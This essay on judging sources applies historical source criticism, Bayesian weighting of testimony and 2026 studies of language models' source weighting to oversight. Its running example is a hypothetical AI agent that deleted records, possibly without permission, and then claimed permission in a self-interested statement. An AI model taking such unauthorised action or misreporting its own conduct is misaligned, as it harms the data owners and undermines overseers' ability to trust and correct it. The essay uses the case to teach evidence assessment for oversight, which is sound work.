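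An honest author can still be badly placed to observe, distracted, or not expert enough to understand what happened. Langlois and Seignobos consider it especially important how long the author waited before writing, and they distrust memoirs as they would second-hand documents. They also warn about statements made under questioning, because every question suggests an answer, or at least the form of one. A reader who has only the answer can't judge how much the question contributed to it.

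Most statements in most documents are second-hand. Even a general describing his own battle relies on what his officers told him. The historian has to trace such a statement back to the person who observed the event, and the people in between matter only because they may have changed it.

A statement is also more likely to be true if it damages the author's own cause, if many readers could have checked it, or if it was so unimportant to the author that they had no reason to lie. These tests require some knowledge of the author. For example, Charles IX of France said that he had organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. Langlois and Seignobos regard this as a false boast, although it looks like a confession.

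Historians' most useful instruction is probably to test each statement separately, because readers naturally sort authors into good and bad, then believe everything from the good ones. One sentence about a sale can contain separate claims about the date, place, buyer, seller and price, and the author may have been in a position to know only some of them. Statements in an authentic document still need testing, because "authentic" means only that the document's origin is certain.

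The tests can establish only one thing with certainty, that a statement is worthless if the person who made it could not have had any information about the matter. Their other results are only probable. Langlois and Seignobos say that a single statement never establishes a fact, and that a historian who has only one should write "Caesar says that" and stop there. An overseer often has to act on a single statement, but the overseer's summary can still use this wording, which adds only a few words. Langlois and Seignobos also warn against too much suspicion, citing Jean Hardouin, a Jesuit scholar who believed that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace.

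### Chains of named transmitters

Historians usually can't trace a report to its original observer because nobody recorded the people who passed it on. Langlois and Seignobos mention one exception, the Arabic collections that list each of these people. The best-known reports of this kind are hadith, accounts of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. A hadith consists of a text and a chain of transmitters, which typically reads "A told us that B told him that C heard the Prophet say".

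Muslim scholars compiled biographical dictionaries of the transmitters, recording their dates, teachers, travels and reputations for honesty and accurate memory. A critic could use these to test each link in a chain of transmission, checking whether the two people lived at the same time and could have met, and whether the recipient was careful. One unreliable transmitter weakened a chain, however good the rest were. Scholars also had different technical terms for chains with a missing name, depending on where the name was missing.

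Critics also paid attention to verbs. A transmitter who said "He told us" claimed to have heard the report directly, while the vaguer "from B" left room for someone unnamed in between. Critics were wary of transmitters known to use the vaguer form to hide a gap. The deletion summary lost this information about how a report was passed on when it changed "a colleague told me" to "confirmed".

A visible chain is only as reliable as the names in it. In 1950 the historian Joseph Schacht argued that later scholars had extended many chains backwards by attaching older and more respected names to the opinions of their own day. Other scholars think he was too sceptical. A chain also doesn't show how the wording changed, which Langlois and Seignobos considered impossible to measure in oral transmission. Critics can partly solve both problems by comparing parallel chains, which is possible only because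 the collectors kept them. If ten chains all pass through one man, he is the only witness for everything before him, and differences between the ten versions show how the text changed after him.

### Historians and students read the same documents

In *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), the educational psychologist Sam Wineburg studied what historians actually do with sources, as opposed to what their manuals recommend. He asked eight historians and eight high school seniors to think aloud while they examined written and pictorial documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolution. The eight texts included eyewitness accounts, newspaper reports, a school textbook and an extract from a historical novel. Participants also ranked the texts by trustworthiness.

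The historians and students differed most clearly in what Wineburg calls sourcing, which means looking at who wrote a document before reading it. According to a companion article, *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the historians did this 98% of the time and the students 31%. *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) lists sourcing as one of three habits that Wineburg identified. Another is corroboration, which means comparing documents with one another.

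General knowledge doesn't explain the gap between the students and the historians very well. The students had strong grades, and two of them could identify more names and terms from the Revolution than one of the historians could. A medievalist who could identify only a third of these names and terms still read the documents much as the specialists did.

The groups also disagreed about the textbook. Historians ranked it last, below the novel, because its author wrote that the colonists "stood their ground", which contradicts both the British and the American eyewitnesses. One student with perfect grades ranked it first because it was "just reporting the facts". Wineburg cites research showing that textbook authors seldom use hedges such as "may" or "perhaps", which are common in historians' own writing, and adds that textbooks usually omit footnotes. Language models can also write summaries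 without hedges or footnotes, a style that these capable students took as a sign of neutrality.

One historian read that the colonists had drawn up in "regular order" and remembered that an earlier document had described their formation. He leafed back and saw that the description came from the novel. He could reject the detail because he could find its source again. One of the students was suspicious of the novel at first, but by the end he was using details from it in his picture of the battle.

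Wineburg also found that historians kept doubting and qualifying their conclusions, while students quickly formed an interpretation and rarely returned to it. The study was small, and it measured how people read more than whether their conclusions were true. Historians can also read too much into a source. Two of them took the word "peasants" in a 1775 diary as a sign of class contempt, though at the time it could simply mean people who worked the land.

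Later researchers used the same approach with other groups. Marino counts three studies that copied the procedure exactly, with teachers, student teachers and high school students. In *Historical Thinking*, Waring and Cowgill repeated part of it with teachers and students and again found gaps in the participants' skills.

On the web, looking at the source first isn't enough, because the people behind a source often write its description. In a 2017 study, Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged unfamiliar websites. Many of the historians and students stayed on a site and relied on its logo, domain name or "About" page. The fact-checkers soon left it and opened new browser tabs to see what other people said about the organisation behind it, a practice called lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in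 less time. This is a reason for overseers to check at least some source descriptors outside the summary, especially if the same model wrote both.

### Beyond a reliability grade

The letter in an intelligence grade rates a source's general record. Historians instead ask whether the author could have known a particular thing, and the answer can differ between claims in the same sentence. In the same 1775 diary, for example, Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, writes that the British commander, Major Pitcairn, insisted until his death that the colonists had fired first, but also that Pitcairn "did not see who fired first". A summary reading "the British commander reported that the colonists fired first" would be accurate, but it would omit the most important fact in the passage, which is that Pitcairn did not see the first shot fired.

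A low grade also encourages readers to discard a source, but historians find uses for biased ones. Universität Hildesheim's *Quellen und Darstellungen*, a handout for history students, distinguishes between tradition, which people created to inform posterity, and remains, which are left over from events, such as letters, files and contracts. People who create tradition choose what to include and usually take sides. Some documents can belong to either group, depending on how the historian uses them. A pamphlet attacking a king may be poor evidence about him but excellent evidence of what his enemies wanted people to believe.

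Most of these tests need the document's original form. A paraphrase removes the handwriting, the spelling mistakes, the official phrases and the order of the details. If a model separately rewords a report and a copy of it, the shared errors that would have exposed the copy may disappear. If it rewords two independent reports, they may sound like copies of each other. Langlois and Seignobos recommended taking notes on separate slips of paper, each giving the exact source and quoting the author's characteristic expressions word for word, which would be a good rule for summaries too.

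Applied to the deletion file, the tests produce a list of questions more than a verdict:

- **The log.** Which program wrote the entry, and does it have the same format as the entries around it? The entry may establish which account deleted the records and when, but its author, a piece of software, had no information about permission. On that subject the log is worthless, however reliable it is otherwise.
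- **The engineer's message.** When did she write it, and what had someone asked her? "There was no permission" could mean that a manager refused, that nobody asked, or that her colleague simply didn't know of any. These are different claims, and only the colleague can say which one was meant.
- **The ticket.** Does it contain any detail that the engineer's message lacks? If so, where did that detail come from?
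- **The agent's statement.** What was the exact prompt? "You had permission, didn't you?" invites a yes. The statement is weak evidence of permission, but it is first-hand evidence of how the agent answers questions about its own conduct, which matters to someone deciding whether to keep it running.

The Hildesheim handout tells students that a text is a source only for the time when it was written, so a 1980 book about Charlemagne is evidence of what people thought about him in 1980. By the same rule, the nine-word summary is evidence of what a language model wrote after processing the file. It adds no testimony beyond the four items, so an overseer who finds it quoted in a later report should trace it back to them.

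## How much a missing source changes a judgement

An overseer usually has to decide how far to believe a statement, whereas a historian who has only one statement can write "Caesar says that" and stop. Elementary probability can show how much the overseer's decision depends on the source. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### One report from one source

Suppose an overseer is judging the claim that the agent in the deletion file lacked permission. If one agent in ten lacked it in earlier incidents of this kind, the overseer's starting probability, or prior, is 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies these odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Legal scholars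 commonly use the same ratio to measure the relevance of trial evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

Now suppose that a source tracks the truth with probability r, meaning that it asserts the claim if the claim is true and doesn't if it is false. Otherwise its words have nothing to do with the facts, perhaps because it is guessing or repeating a rumour, and it asserts the claim with probability a. If the claim is true, the source can assert it either by tracking the truth or by luck. If the claim is false, only luck remains. So:

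likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

With a = 0.5, a report from a source that isn't tracking the truth is as random as a coin flip. The table compares a good source, a weak source, and one that could be either.

| Source | r | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.68 |
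| Weak | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.31 |

For the good source, odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, which is a probability of 19/28, or 0.68. The last row describes an overseer whose summary omits the source and who, before reading the report, thinks either source was equally likely to have been asked. The correct method is to average the chances of the report across the two sources, which gives a ratio of 4, rather than to average the two ratios, which would give about 10. The overseer ends up at 0.31 whichever source made the report.

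Suppose there are 2,000 incidents, half covered by a good source and half by a weak one. The good source reports a lack of permission 140 times and is right 95 times. The weak source does so 380 times and is right 65 times. Of the 520 reports, 160 (31%) are true. That figure is unbiased, but an overseer who knows the sources can act on the good source's 140 reports and look for more evidence on the other 380. Without the sources, all 520 reports look alike, so the overseer can either act on all of them and be wrong 360 times or ignore them all and miss 160 real cases.

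Researchers use similar arithmetic to test language models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that models' answers did not shift by the right amount when a source's stated accuracy changed.

### What goes into r

A single number for reliability hides several different questions. David Schum, who studied the logic of evidence for decades, separates them in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*. He first asks whether a witness is competent, which requires access to the event and enough understanding to report it. He then asks whether the witness is credible, which has three parts:

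- veracity, or whether witnesses believe what they are saying;
- objectivity, or whether they formed the belief from what they observed and not from what they expected or wanted;
- observational sensitivity, or how well they could see or hear under the conditions at the time.

A source can be highly competent but have no credibility, or the reverse. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) write in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* that intelligence analysts often mistakenly treat a source's competence as evidence of its credibility.

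Source access has a large effect in the model. Suppose a source would track the truth with probability 0.9 if it could know about the permission, but there is only an even chance that it could. Then r is 0.45, the ratio is 2.6, and the overseer's probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.23. Finding out whether the source had access would move that probability to 0.68 or back to 0.1, so it is very useful to ask how the source would know.

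This calculation assumes that people without access still give an opinion half the time. If they nearly always admit that they don't know, then a source speaking at all is some evidence of access. With a = 0.1, the same source would bring the overseer's probability to about 0.5.

Motive mainly affects a, the chance that the source would make the claim regardless of the facts. With r fixed at 0.6, a claim from an engineer who dislikes the agent and would usually blame it anyway (a = 0.9) raises the overseer's probability that the claim is true to 0.23. The same claim from an engineer who built the agent and would hate to blame it (a = 0.1) raises it to 0.64. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, showing that evidence from a poor observer who is reluctant to testify can be as strong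 as evidence from a good observer who is eager to. It also notes that a biased witness isn't necessarily lying.

The agent has a strong motive to say it had permission. Suppose that r is 0.6 for the agent and that, when it isn't tracking the truth, it claims to have had permission 95% of the time. Its statement is still 2.6 times as probable if it did have permission. Adding that statement to the good source's report lowers the overseer's probability from 0.68 to 0.45, so a summary that leaves out the agent's self-interested statement could change the decision.

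Schum and Martin argue that a witness's silence, or a failure to produce a document, can sometimes be stronger evidence than a direct answer. If the company records 80% of the permissions it grants, a missing record is five times as likely if permission was not granted as if it was. That alone raises the overseer's probability that there was no permission from 0.1 to 0.36, slightly more than a report from a source with r = 0.6 would. But the overseer needs to know that someone looked for the record, and how complete the records are.

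### Copies and chains

If two independent sources with r = 0.6 both report a lack of permission, the overseer multiplies the odds by 4 twice and reaches a probability of 0.64. If the second report is a copy, it was certain to agree with the first, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the overseer should stay at 0.31. An overseer who counts the original and three copies as four independent reports will reach 0.97.

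Sometimes nobody knows whether a report is a copy. If there is an even chance that it is, the two reports together have a ratio of 6, which gives a probability of 0.40. This is much closer to the result for a copy than for two witnesses, so possible corroboration should count for less than half as much as actual corroboration. Shared mistakes of the kind historians look for, or a formal record of which claims rest on which sources, could settle the question.

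Even independent witnesses can add less than they seem to. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the agent is unsafe, and unsafe agents act without permission three times as often as safe ones. Witnesses can at most make the overseer certain that the agent acted without permission, so the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" can't rise above 3, however many witnesses there are. Schum and Martin call this kind of testimony redundant. If the first witness is nearly certain to be right, the second adds almost nothing.

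One study tested how much weight people give a second witness who agrees with the first. Over five and a half weeks, 20 Rice University students judged the evidence in 12 invented criminal cases. When the students gave one likelihood ratio for each witness, they gave the second of two agreeing witnesses about as much weight as the first. In another part of the study, the same students estimated the separate probabilities behind each ratio, such as the chance that a witness would report something if it were false. When the researchers combined these estimates, the second witness's weight was well below the first's in all four test cases.

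Students had even more trouble with contradictions. In 57 of 120 judgements, they gave a contradicting witness no weight or counted the testimony as support for the witness it contradicted, although their own detailed estimates implied that it should count against that witness. The study measured whether students' judgements matched their own estimates, because there were no correct weights to compare them with. It suggests that people can handle dependent evidence if someone breaks the question down for them, which a one-sentence summary does not do.

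Relaying weakens evidence in a different way. Suppose that a colleague, an engineer and a summarising model each have a 0.9 chance of keeping the link to the truth intact, and that if the link breaks at any point, the final report is a coin flip. The chance that the whole chain stays intact is r = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 for a direct report to 6.4, and the probability from 0.68 to 0.41. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker multiplies reliabilities in the same way in *From Unreliable Sources*, which applies probability to intelligence from human sources. If a source with a reliability of 0.9 passes on information with a reliability of 0.5, the resulting reliability is 0.45.

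The order of the links doesn't matter as long as each depends only on the one before it. A careful model at the end of the chain can't make up for a careless remark at the beginning. In real hearsay, the colleague may also have observed nothing, or may never have said what the engineer reports, and Schum and Martin had to build both possibilities into their formulas. When nobody names the people in the chain, Schum considers the report no better than rumour.

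### When different claims fit together

Witnesses often report different things that seem to belong to one story. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) work out when this should increase a reader's confidence. They imagine a murder inquiry in which one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife.

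The fit between the witnesses' accounts supports the story only if the witnesses are independent, and witnesses who have never spoken to one another may still not be. If all three saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it, the story rests on one observation. The sources must also be partially reliable, because a reader can believe sources that always tell the truth whether or not the story fits together, and any fit between random answers is luck.

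For equally reliable, independent sources, Bovens and Hartmann derive a formula for the probability that everything the sources reported is true. For two reports it is:

probability = w₀ / (w₀ + w₁x + w₂x²)

Here w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the prior probabilities that none, exactly one or both of the claims are false, and x is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so 0.25 for a source with r = 0.6. Suppose one witness reports that the agent lacked permission and another reports that it switched off an alert beforehand. The prior probability that both claims are true is 0.1. If the claims must be either both true or both false, w₁ is 0 and the posterior probability that both are true is 0.64, the same as for two witnesses to a single fact. If the prior probability that exactly one is true is 0.4, the posterior falls to 0.43.

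When a model turns scattered remarks into a smooth story, they can seem to fit together better than they do. The overseer needs to see the separate claims to judge how well they fit.

Their measure of reliability also separates trust in a report from trust in its source. It equals 1 minus x, so it reaches its maximum whenever a source never makes a false report, even if the source misses most true events. For example, if a log records only half of all deletions but never records a false one, an entry proves that a deletion took place, but the lack of an entry is a poor basis for concluding that none did.

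Agreement on an unlikely detail can be especially strong evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses how an implausible report from several independent witnesses may deserve more confidence than a plausible one. In Tucker's example, two people who say they can't remember a seven-digit code are asked to guess it, and both give the same number. Suppose that each has only a 0.1 chance of tracking the truth and otherwise picks a number at random. The probability that the number is right rises from 0.1 after one answer to above 0.9999 after two matching answers, because there were ten million numbers to choose from. On the question of permission, two sources this weak would raise the overseer's probability only from 0.1 to 0.14.

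Detail makes an account more credible only when a second source supplies the same detail independently. A more detailed story from a single source is less likely to be true, because more of it has to be right. Tucker thinks American and German officials believed Curveball partly because his account was so elaborate.

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement can help when each report is worthless by itself. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) cites several proofs that it can't under certain conditions. The simple model gives the same answer, since a source with r = 0 has a ratio of 1, and the product of ones is one. Tucker's example works because the two people may remember more than they realise. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that the proofs don't apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details.

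### Where the numbers are weak

Overseers rarely know r. Past accuracy is a poor guide when a source has made only a few reports, and Tucker warns that an enemy can build a good record with true but trivial information before telling one damaging lie. Someone who can only place r between 0.5 and 0.8 should end up with a probability between 0.25 and 0.50. That range is wide, but it may be enough to show that the evidence doesn't yet justify shutting the agent down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics of using probability in court have long objected that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a person's guilt. The model is safer for comparing sources than for producing a verdict.

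Sources can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Tucker points out that members of the Iraqi opposition shared an interest in saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and were likely to say so even without a common source. Before Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, Maronite Christian sources assured Israeli intelligence that its troops would be welcomed as liberators. If two sources with r = 0.6 are always wrong at the same time, their agreement is worth no more than that of a report and its copy, 0.31. An overseer therefore needs to know the sources' interests as well as whether they spoke to each other.

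A surprising report should also lower the reader's opinion of an unfamiliar source. In the example with the good and weak sources, the overseer began by thinking each source equally likely to have made the report. The report lowers the probability that it came from the good source to 0.27, because the weak source makes many more false reports. If nine agents in ten had lacked permission, the same report would have raised that probability to 0.58. Updating this way is reasonable, but it can lead an overseer with a mistaken prior to distrust an honest source.

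Agreement can raise trust in the same way. In a worked example in *A defense of Columbo* (2010), witnesses report the colours of balls drawn from a box, and later reports raise the probability that the first witness told the truth from 85% to 95%. Tucker rejects inferring reliability from agreement, because enemies can plant many false reports that support one another. His objection is to assuming that the witnesses are independent. The arithmetic is sound if they are, but a reader who sees only agreeing reports can't tell whether the witnesses are independent or coordinating a deception.

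### When the source adds nothing

Source information matters less when the overseer can check the claim directly. Anyone with access to the database can see whether the records are gone, and then it hardly matters who reported them missing. The same would be true of the permission if the company kept a complete and secure register. If the register might be incomplete or the agent could have edited it, the overseer has to judge its reliability like that of any other source.

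The source also doesn't matter when the decision would be the same either way. Suppose the overseer will restore the records from a backup if there is even a 10% chance that the agent lacked permission. That chance is 68% with the good source and 17% with the weak one, so the overseer should restore the records in both cases. But if shutting the agent down requires better than even odds, the overseer needs to know which source the evidence came from.

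## How language models weigh one source against another

The deletion file passes through a model before it reaches the overseer. If the engineer and the agent disagree about permission, the model can report both claims or only one, and the overseer can weigh only the sources the model passes on. Several experiments published in 2026 measure how well models weigh sources. Most use short-answer questions instead of summaries, so they show how a source affects a model's answer but only indirectly what a summary would include.

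### Reliable and unreliable news sites

The largest experiment is in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984, and record its answer as the prior. They then tell the model that a particular news site gave a particular answer, and ask again. The new answer is the posterior, and its distance from the prior measures the claim's influence on the model.

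Each claim was either the true answer or the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The 132 news sites ranged from obscure to very popular, and half of them scored below a cut-off on an index that combines several professional reliability ratings. With 4,248 questions and 13 models, the experiment had nearly 670,000 trials.

The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between how far a model moves and how reliable the site is. A model that ignores reliability scores 0, and the maximum is 1. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When the same claim came from two different sites, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51 or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their movement correlated about twice as strongly with a site's popularity as with its reliability, but both correlations were weak (0.07 and 0.03 overall). The researchers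 suspect that models learn to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

Larger and newer models were generally better at judging the claims themselves. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5 scored only 0.032 on source discernment, lower than the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest this may be because general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, while judging a source takes knowledge of that source.

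A low score could mean that models can't tell which sites are reliable, or that they can but don't use this information. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that made the model rate the site from 0 to 1 before answering. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional index, so the models could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 against the professional index and 0.46 against the models' own ratings. The models' answers therefore followed their own ratings much more closely than the sites' actual reliability, but still not consistently. The figure of 0.46 probably overstates how much models rely on their ratings without such a prompt, because it also told them to shift their answers further for reliable sources.

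The researchers tried four prompts in all:

- Rating the source first improved source discernment.
- Describing the task as Bayesian updating, with more weight for reliable sources, also improved it. But the models then moved too far in general and abandoned more correct answers.
- Asking the model whether its original answer was correct helped it to keep correct answers.
- Asking it to think step by step improved two measures of how well it judged the claims, but the researchers do not list source discernment among the gains.

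Even a sensible model might score low. In almost half of the trials the model didn't change its answer at all, and a model that is highly confident in its answer is right to ignore even a good source. A news site's general reliability is also weak evidence that it had access to Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. Still, a careful reader would change their answer at least slightly more for a respected newspaper than for a fringe site, and most of the 299 American users the researchers surveyed agreed that a model should.

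The models may also have discounted the claims as hearsay, since they had only the user's word that the site had made them. The researchers tested this on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by telling them that they had searched the web and verified the site's statement, or by presenting the statement as a search result. Source discernment stayed close to zero.

GPT-5 was the newest model in the experiment. Models released since, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, may be better at source discernment, although newer models in the experiment did not consistently beat older ones.

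Models also used outside claims best on subjects they already answered accurately. This is a problem for an overseer, who mostly needs help with files the model has never seen.

### Conflicting documents

The people in such a file usually have no public reputation either. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the model from relying on background knowledge by inventing both the facts and the sources. They made pairs of equally plausible tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations, with the two tables differing in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user.

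Thirteen open-weight models had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the source labels changed the probability of each answer, and "preference" here means only that change. They showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

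This ranking is a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the sources, but it ignores whether a source was in a position to know. In the deletion file, a manager who personally refused permission is a better source on whether permission was given than an official report by someone who never asked the manager.

Nothing in the tables showed which version was right, so "Can't be answered" was arguably the best answer. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13%, even with the sources shown. A summariser with the same tendency would state one side of a conflict as the answer, and the overseer would not learn that the sources disagreed.

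The most worrying result concerns repetition. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, the source type the models had ranked lowest, and varied how the claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appeared | Sources | Copies of the table | Average change in preference | Preferred side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One table naming two users | 2 | 1 | 6 points | Government |
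| Two tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 34 points | Social media |
| Two tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30 points | Social media |

The models responded to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of sources. Repeating one user's table was enough to reverse their preference for the government table, even though the repetition adds no evidence. Naming two users on one table made little difference, though that might be real corroboration. If a retrieval system puts both the engineer's message and the ticket into a model's input, the model faces the situation in the last row.

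Telling models to consider each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to answer questions with a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and it also worked for types of source not in the training data.

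The training preserves whatever preferences the model already had, including mistaken ones. It also made the model treat two users' separate tables more like one table naming both users, so the model may undervalue real corroboration. In this artificial test, deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem. Real-world copies are harder to find because people reword them, and nobody has shown that the training works on realistic documents.

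### Choosing which story to pass on

Summarisers also choose which documents to use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examined how 12 mostly small models chose between news stories, research papers and online sellers. In the controlled tests, two items had the same content but different source labels, so any consistent preference had to come from the label. Several models strongly preferred some labels over others, and the larger models' preferences were generally stronger.

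The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. For each event, a model saw one article of each kind and chose one. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices largely followed the names, so they often chose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

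Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference and sometimes strengthened it. Prompts were more effective at adding a criterion than at removing one. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price.

Some of the preferences were sensible. In reading lists, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. This is better than a fixed ranking because it takes account of a source's likely expertise.

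Other preferences depended on how the label was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle. Models also reacted differently to the year a source was established than to its equivalent age in years. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by imitating a trusted name. The summariser an overseer relies on may also undervalue a good source whose label it does not recognise.

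An outlet's name can even outweigh visible flaws in an article. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models pictures of news pages, changing only the outlet's name or logo at the top. For eight outlets, one model's credibility judgements correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. A poorly sourced article still got a favourable judgement when it carried a well-known name. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the question was whether the page was a credible *news source*, and an outlet's reputation is a fair basis for answering that. Naming an author or citing an authority in the text did not have the same effect as the outlet's name. This finding is more useful for summaries, because most source cues in an overseer's file are of this less conspicuous kind.

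### "Someone said that"

The engineer's message differs from a first-hand statement only in the words "a colleague told me". Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether wording like this changes how much a model revises its judgment. Each item describes a situation and asks how likely a conclusion is. A further sentence then makes the conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. The further sentence is introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

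The experiment covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the sentence was stated as fact, the average movement in the right direction was 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when "someone" said it. The other two showed no clear difference.

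GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points for a stated fact and 5.4 points less for a reported one, a discount of about a fifth. A reader would apply the same discount if they thought the remark was 80% likely to be true and would keep their original estimate if it were false. That much trust seems generous for a remark by an unknown person, but it isn't absurd. Jhang does not specify the right size for the discount, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader.

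More answers also moved the wrong way when the evidence was worded as hearsay. The share rose from 8% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A discount for hearsay should shrink the movement but not reverse it. Some of the extra reversals may be noise, since a model's answers vary a little between runs and this variation can more easily reverse a smaller movement.

Researchers can also test this in Turkish, whose grammar can mark how a speaker came to know something. The past-tense ending *-DI* traditionally suggests that the speaker saw the event or is committed to the claim, and *-mIş* suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, while "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that he apparently or reportedly did.

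In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". Both sentences report what someone else said, so only the trustworthiness of the source differs. People used *-DI* in 48.5% of completions for trusted sources and 36.5% for less trusted ones, where they used *-mIş* correspondingly more often.

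The 10 models did not reliably shift the way people did. When writing its own completions, Gemma 3 27B shifted in the human direction, from 98.5% *-DI* for trusted sources to 88.9% for less trusted ones, while Orbita shifted the opposite way. When the models had to choose between two endings, most leaned slightly in the human direction, but no single model's result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Many of the models were small, and several often failed to produce a usable past-tense verb, so weak Turkish may explain part of the gap between the models and people.

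Jhang's experiment measures whether a report changes a model's estimate, and the Turkish experiment measures whether trust in the source shows in the model's wording. An overseer needs both measurements, because a model could discount a rumour correctly in its estimate and still state it as fact.

### Recognising a reliable source and using it

Schuster and colleagues found a consistent ranking of sources, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found that reliability hardly mattered. The results probably differ because the tasks were different. In the experiment with tables, the model was shown two sources of obviously different kinds side by side and had no other information about the facts. In the experiment with news sites, a single site contradicted an answer that the model had already given.

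*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that the effect of an outside claim depends on its source, but also on how strongly the model already favoured the claimed answer and how competent the model is on the problem. A source label probably has the most influence when the model has little other basis for choosing an answer.

A model may correctly identify the more reliable source and still give that little weight in its choices. Researchers can rule out ignorance of the sources by stating each source's record in the prompt, as in a test in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), where a source's earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) also tested separately whether models recognised the better source and whether they relied on it. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the sources' histories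 changed the final choices by only about 0.7 percentage points, both overall and in the cases where the model had correctly identified the more reliable source. Other models were about as good at identifying the better source, but it influenced their choices much more.

A model's own account of its trust is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the choices the models made between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct answers showed the same preference more strongly than the choices did, but in 38 they showed the opposite preference. Khan and colleagues found that stated and actual preferences matched well for some models and badly for others. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a model can check a claim, explicitly reject it, and still base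 its answer on it.

A model can write that "the engineer's message is hearsay and should be treated with caution" without treating it with caution. To test whether the source affects the model's judgment, an overseer's technical staff could give it the deletion file twice, attributing the remark once to the manager who grants permissions and once to an unnamed colleague. If the model writes "confirmed" in both summaries, it is ignoring the source.

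The same paper found that a model's typical mistakes spread especially easily when an outside source makes them too. If another copy of the same model wrote one of the documents in the file, the summariser's agreement with that document is not an independent check.

### Prejudice in weighing sources

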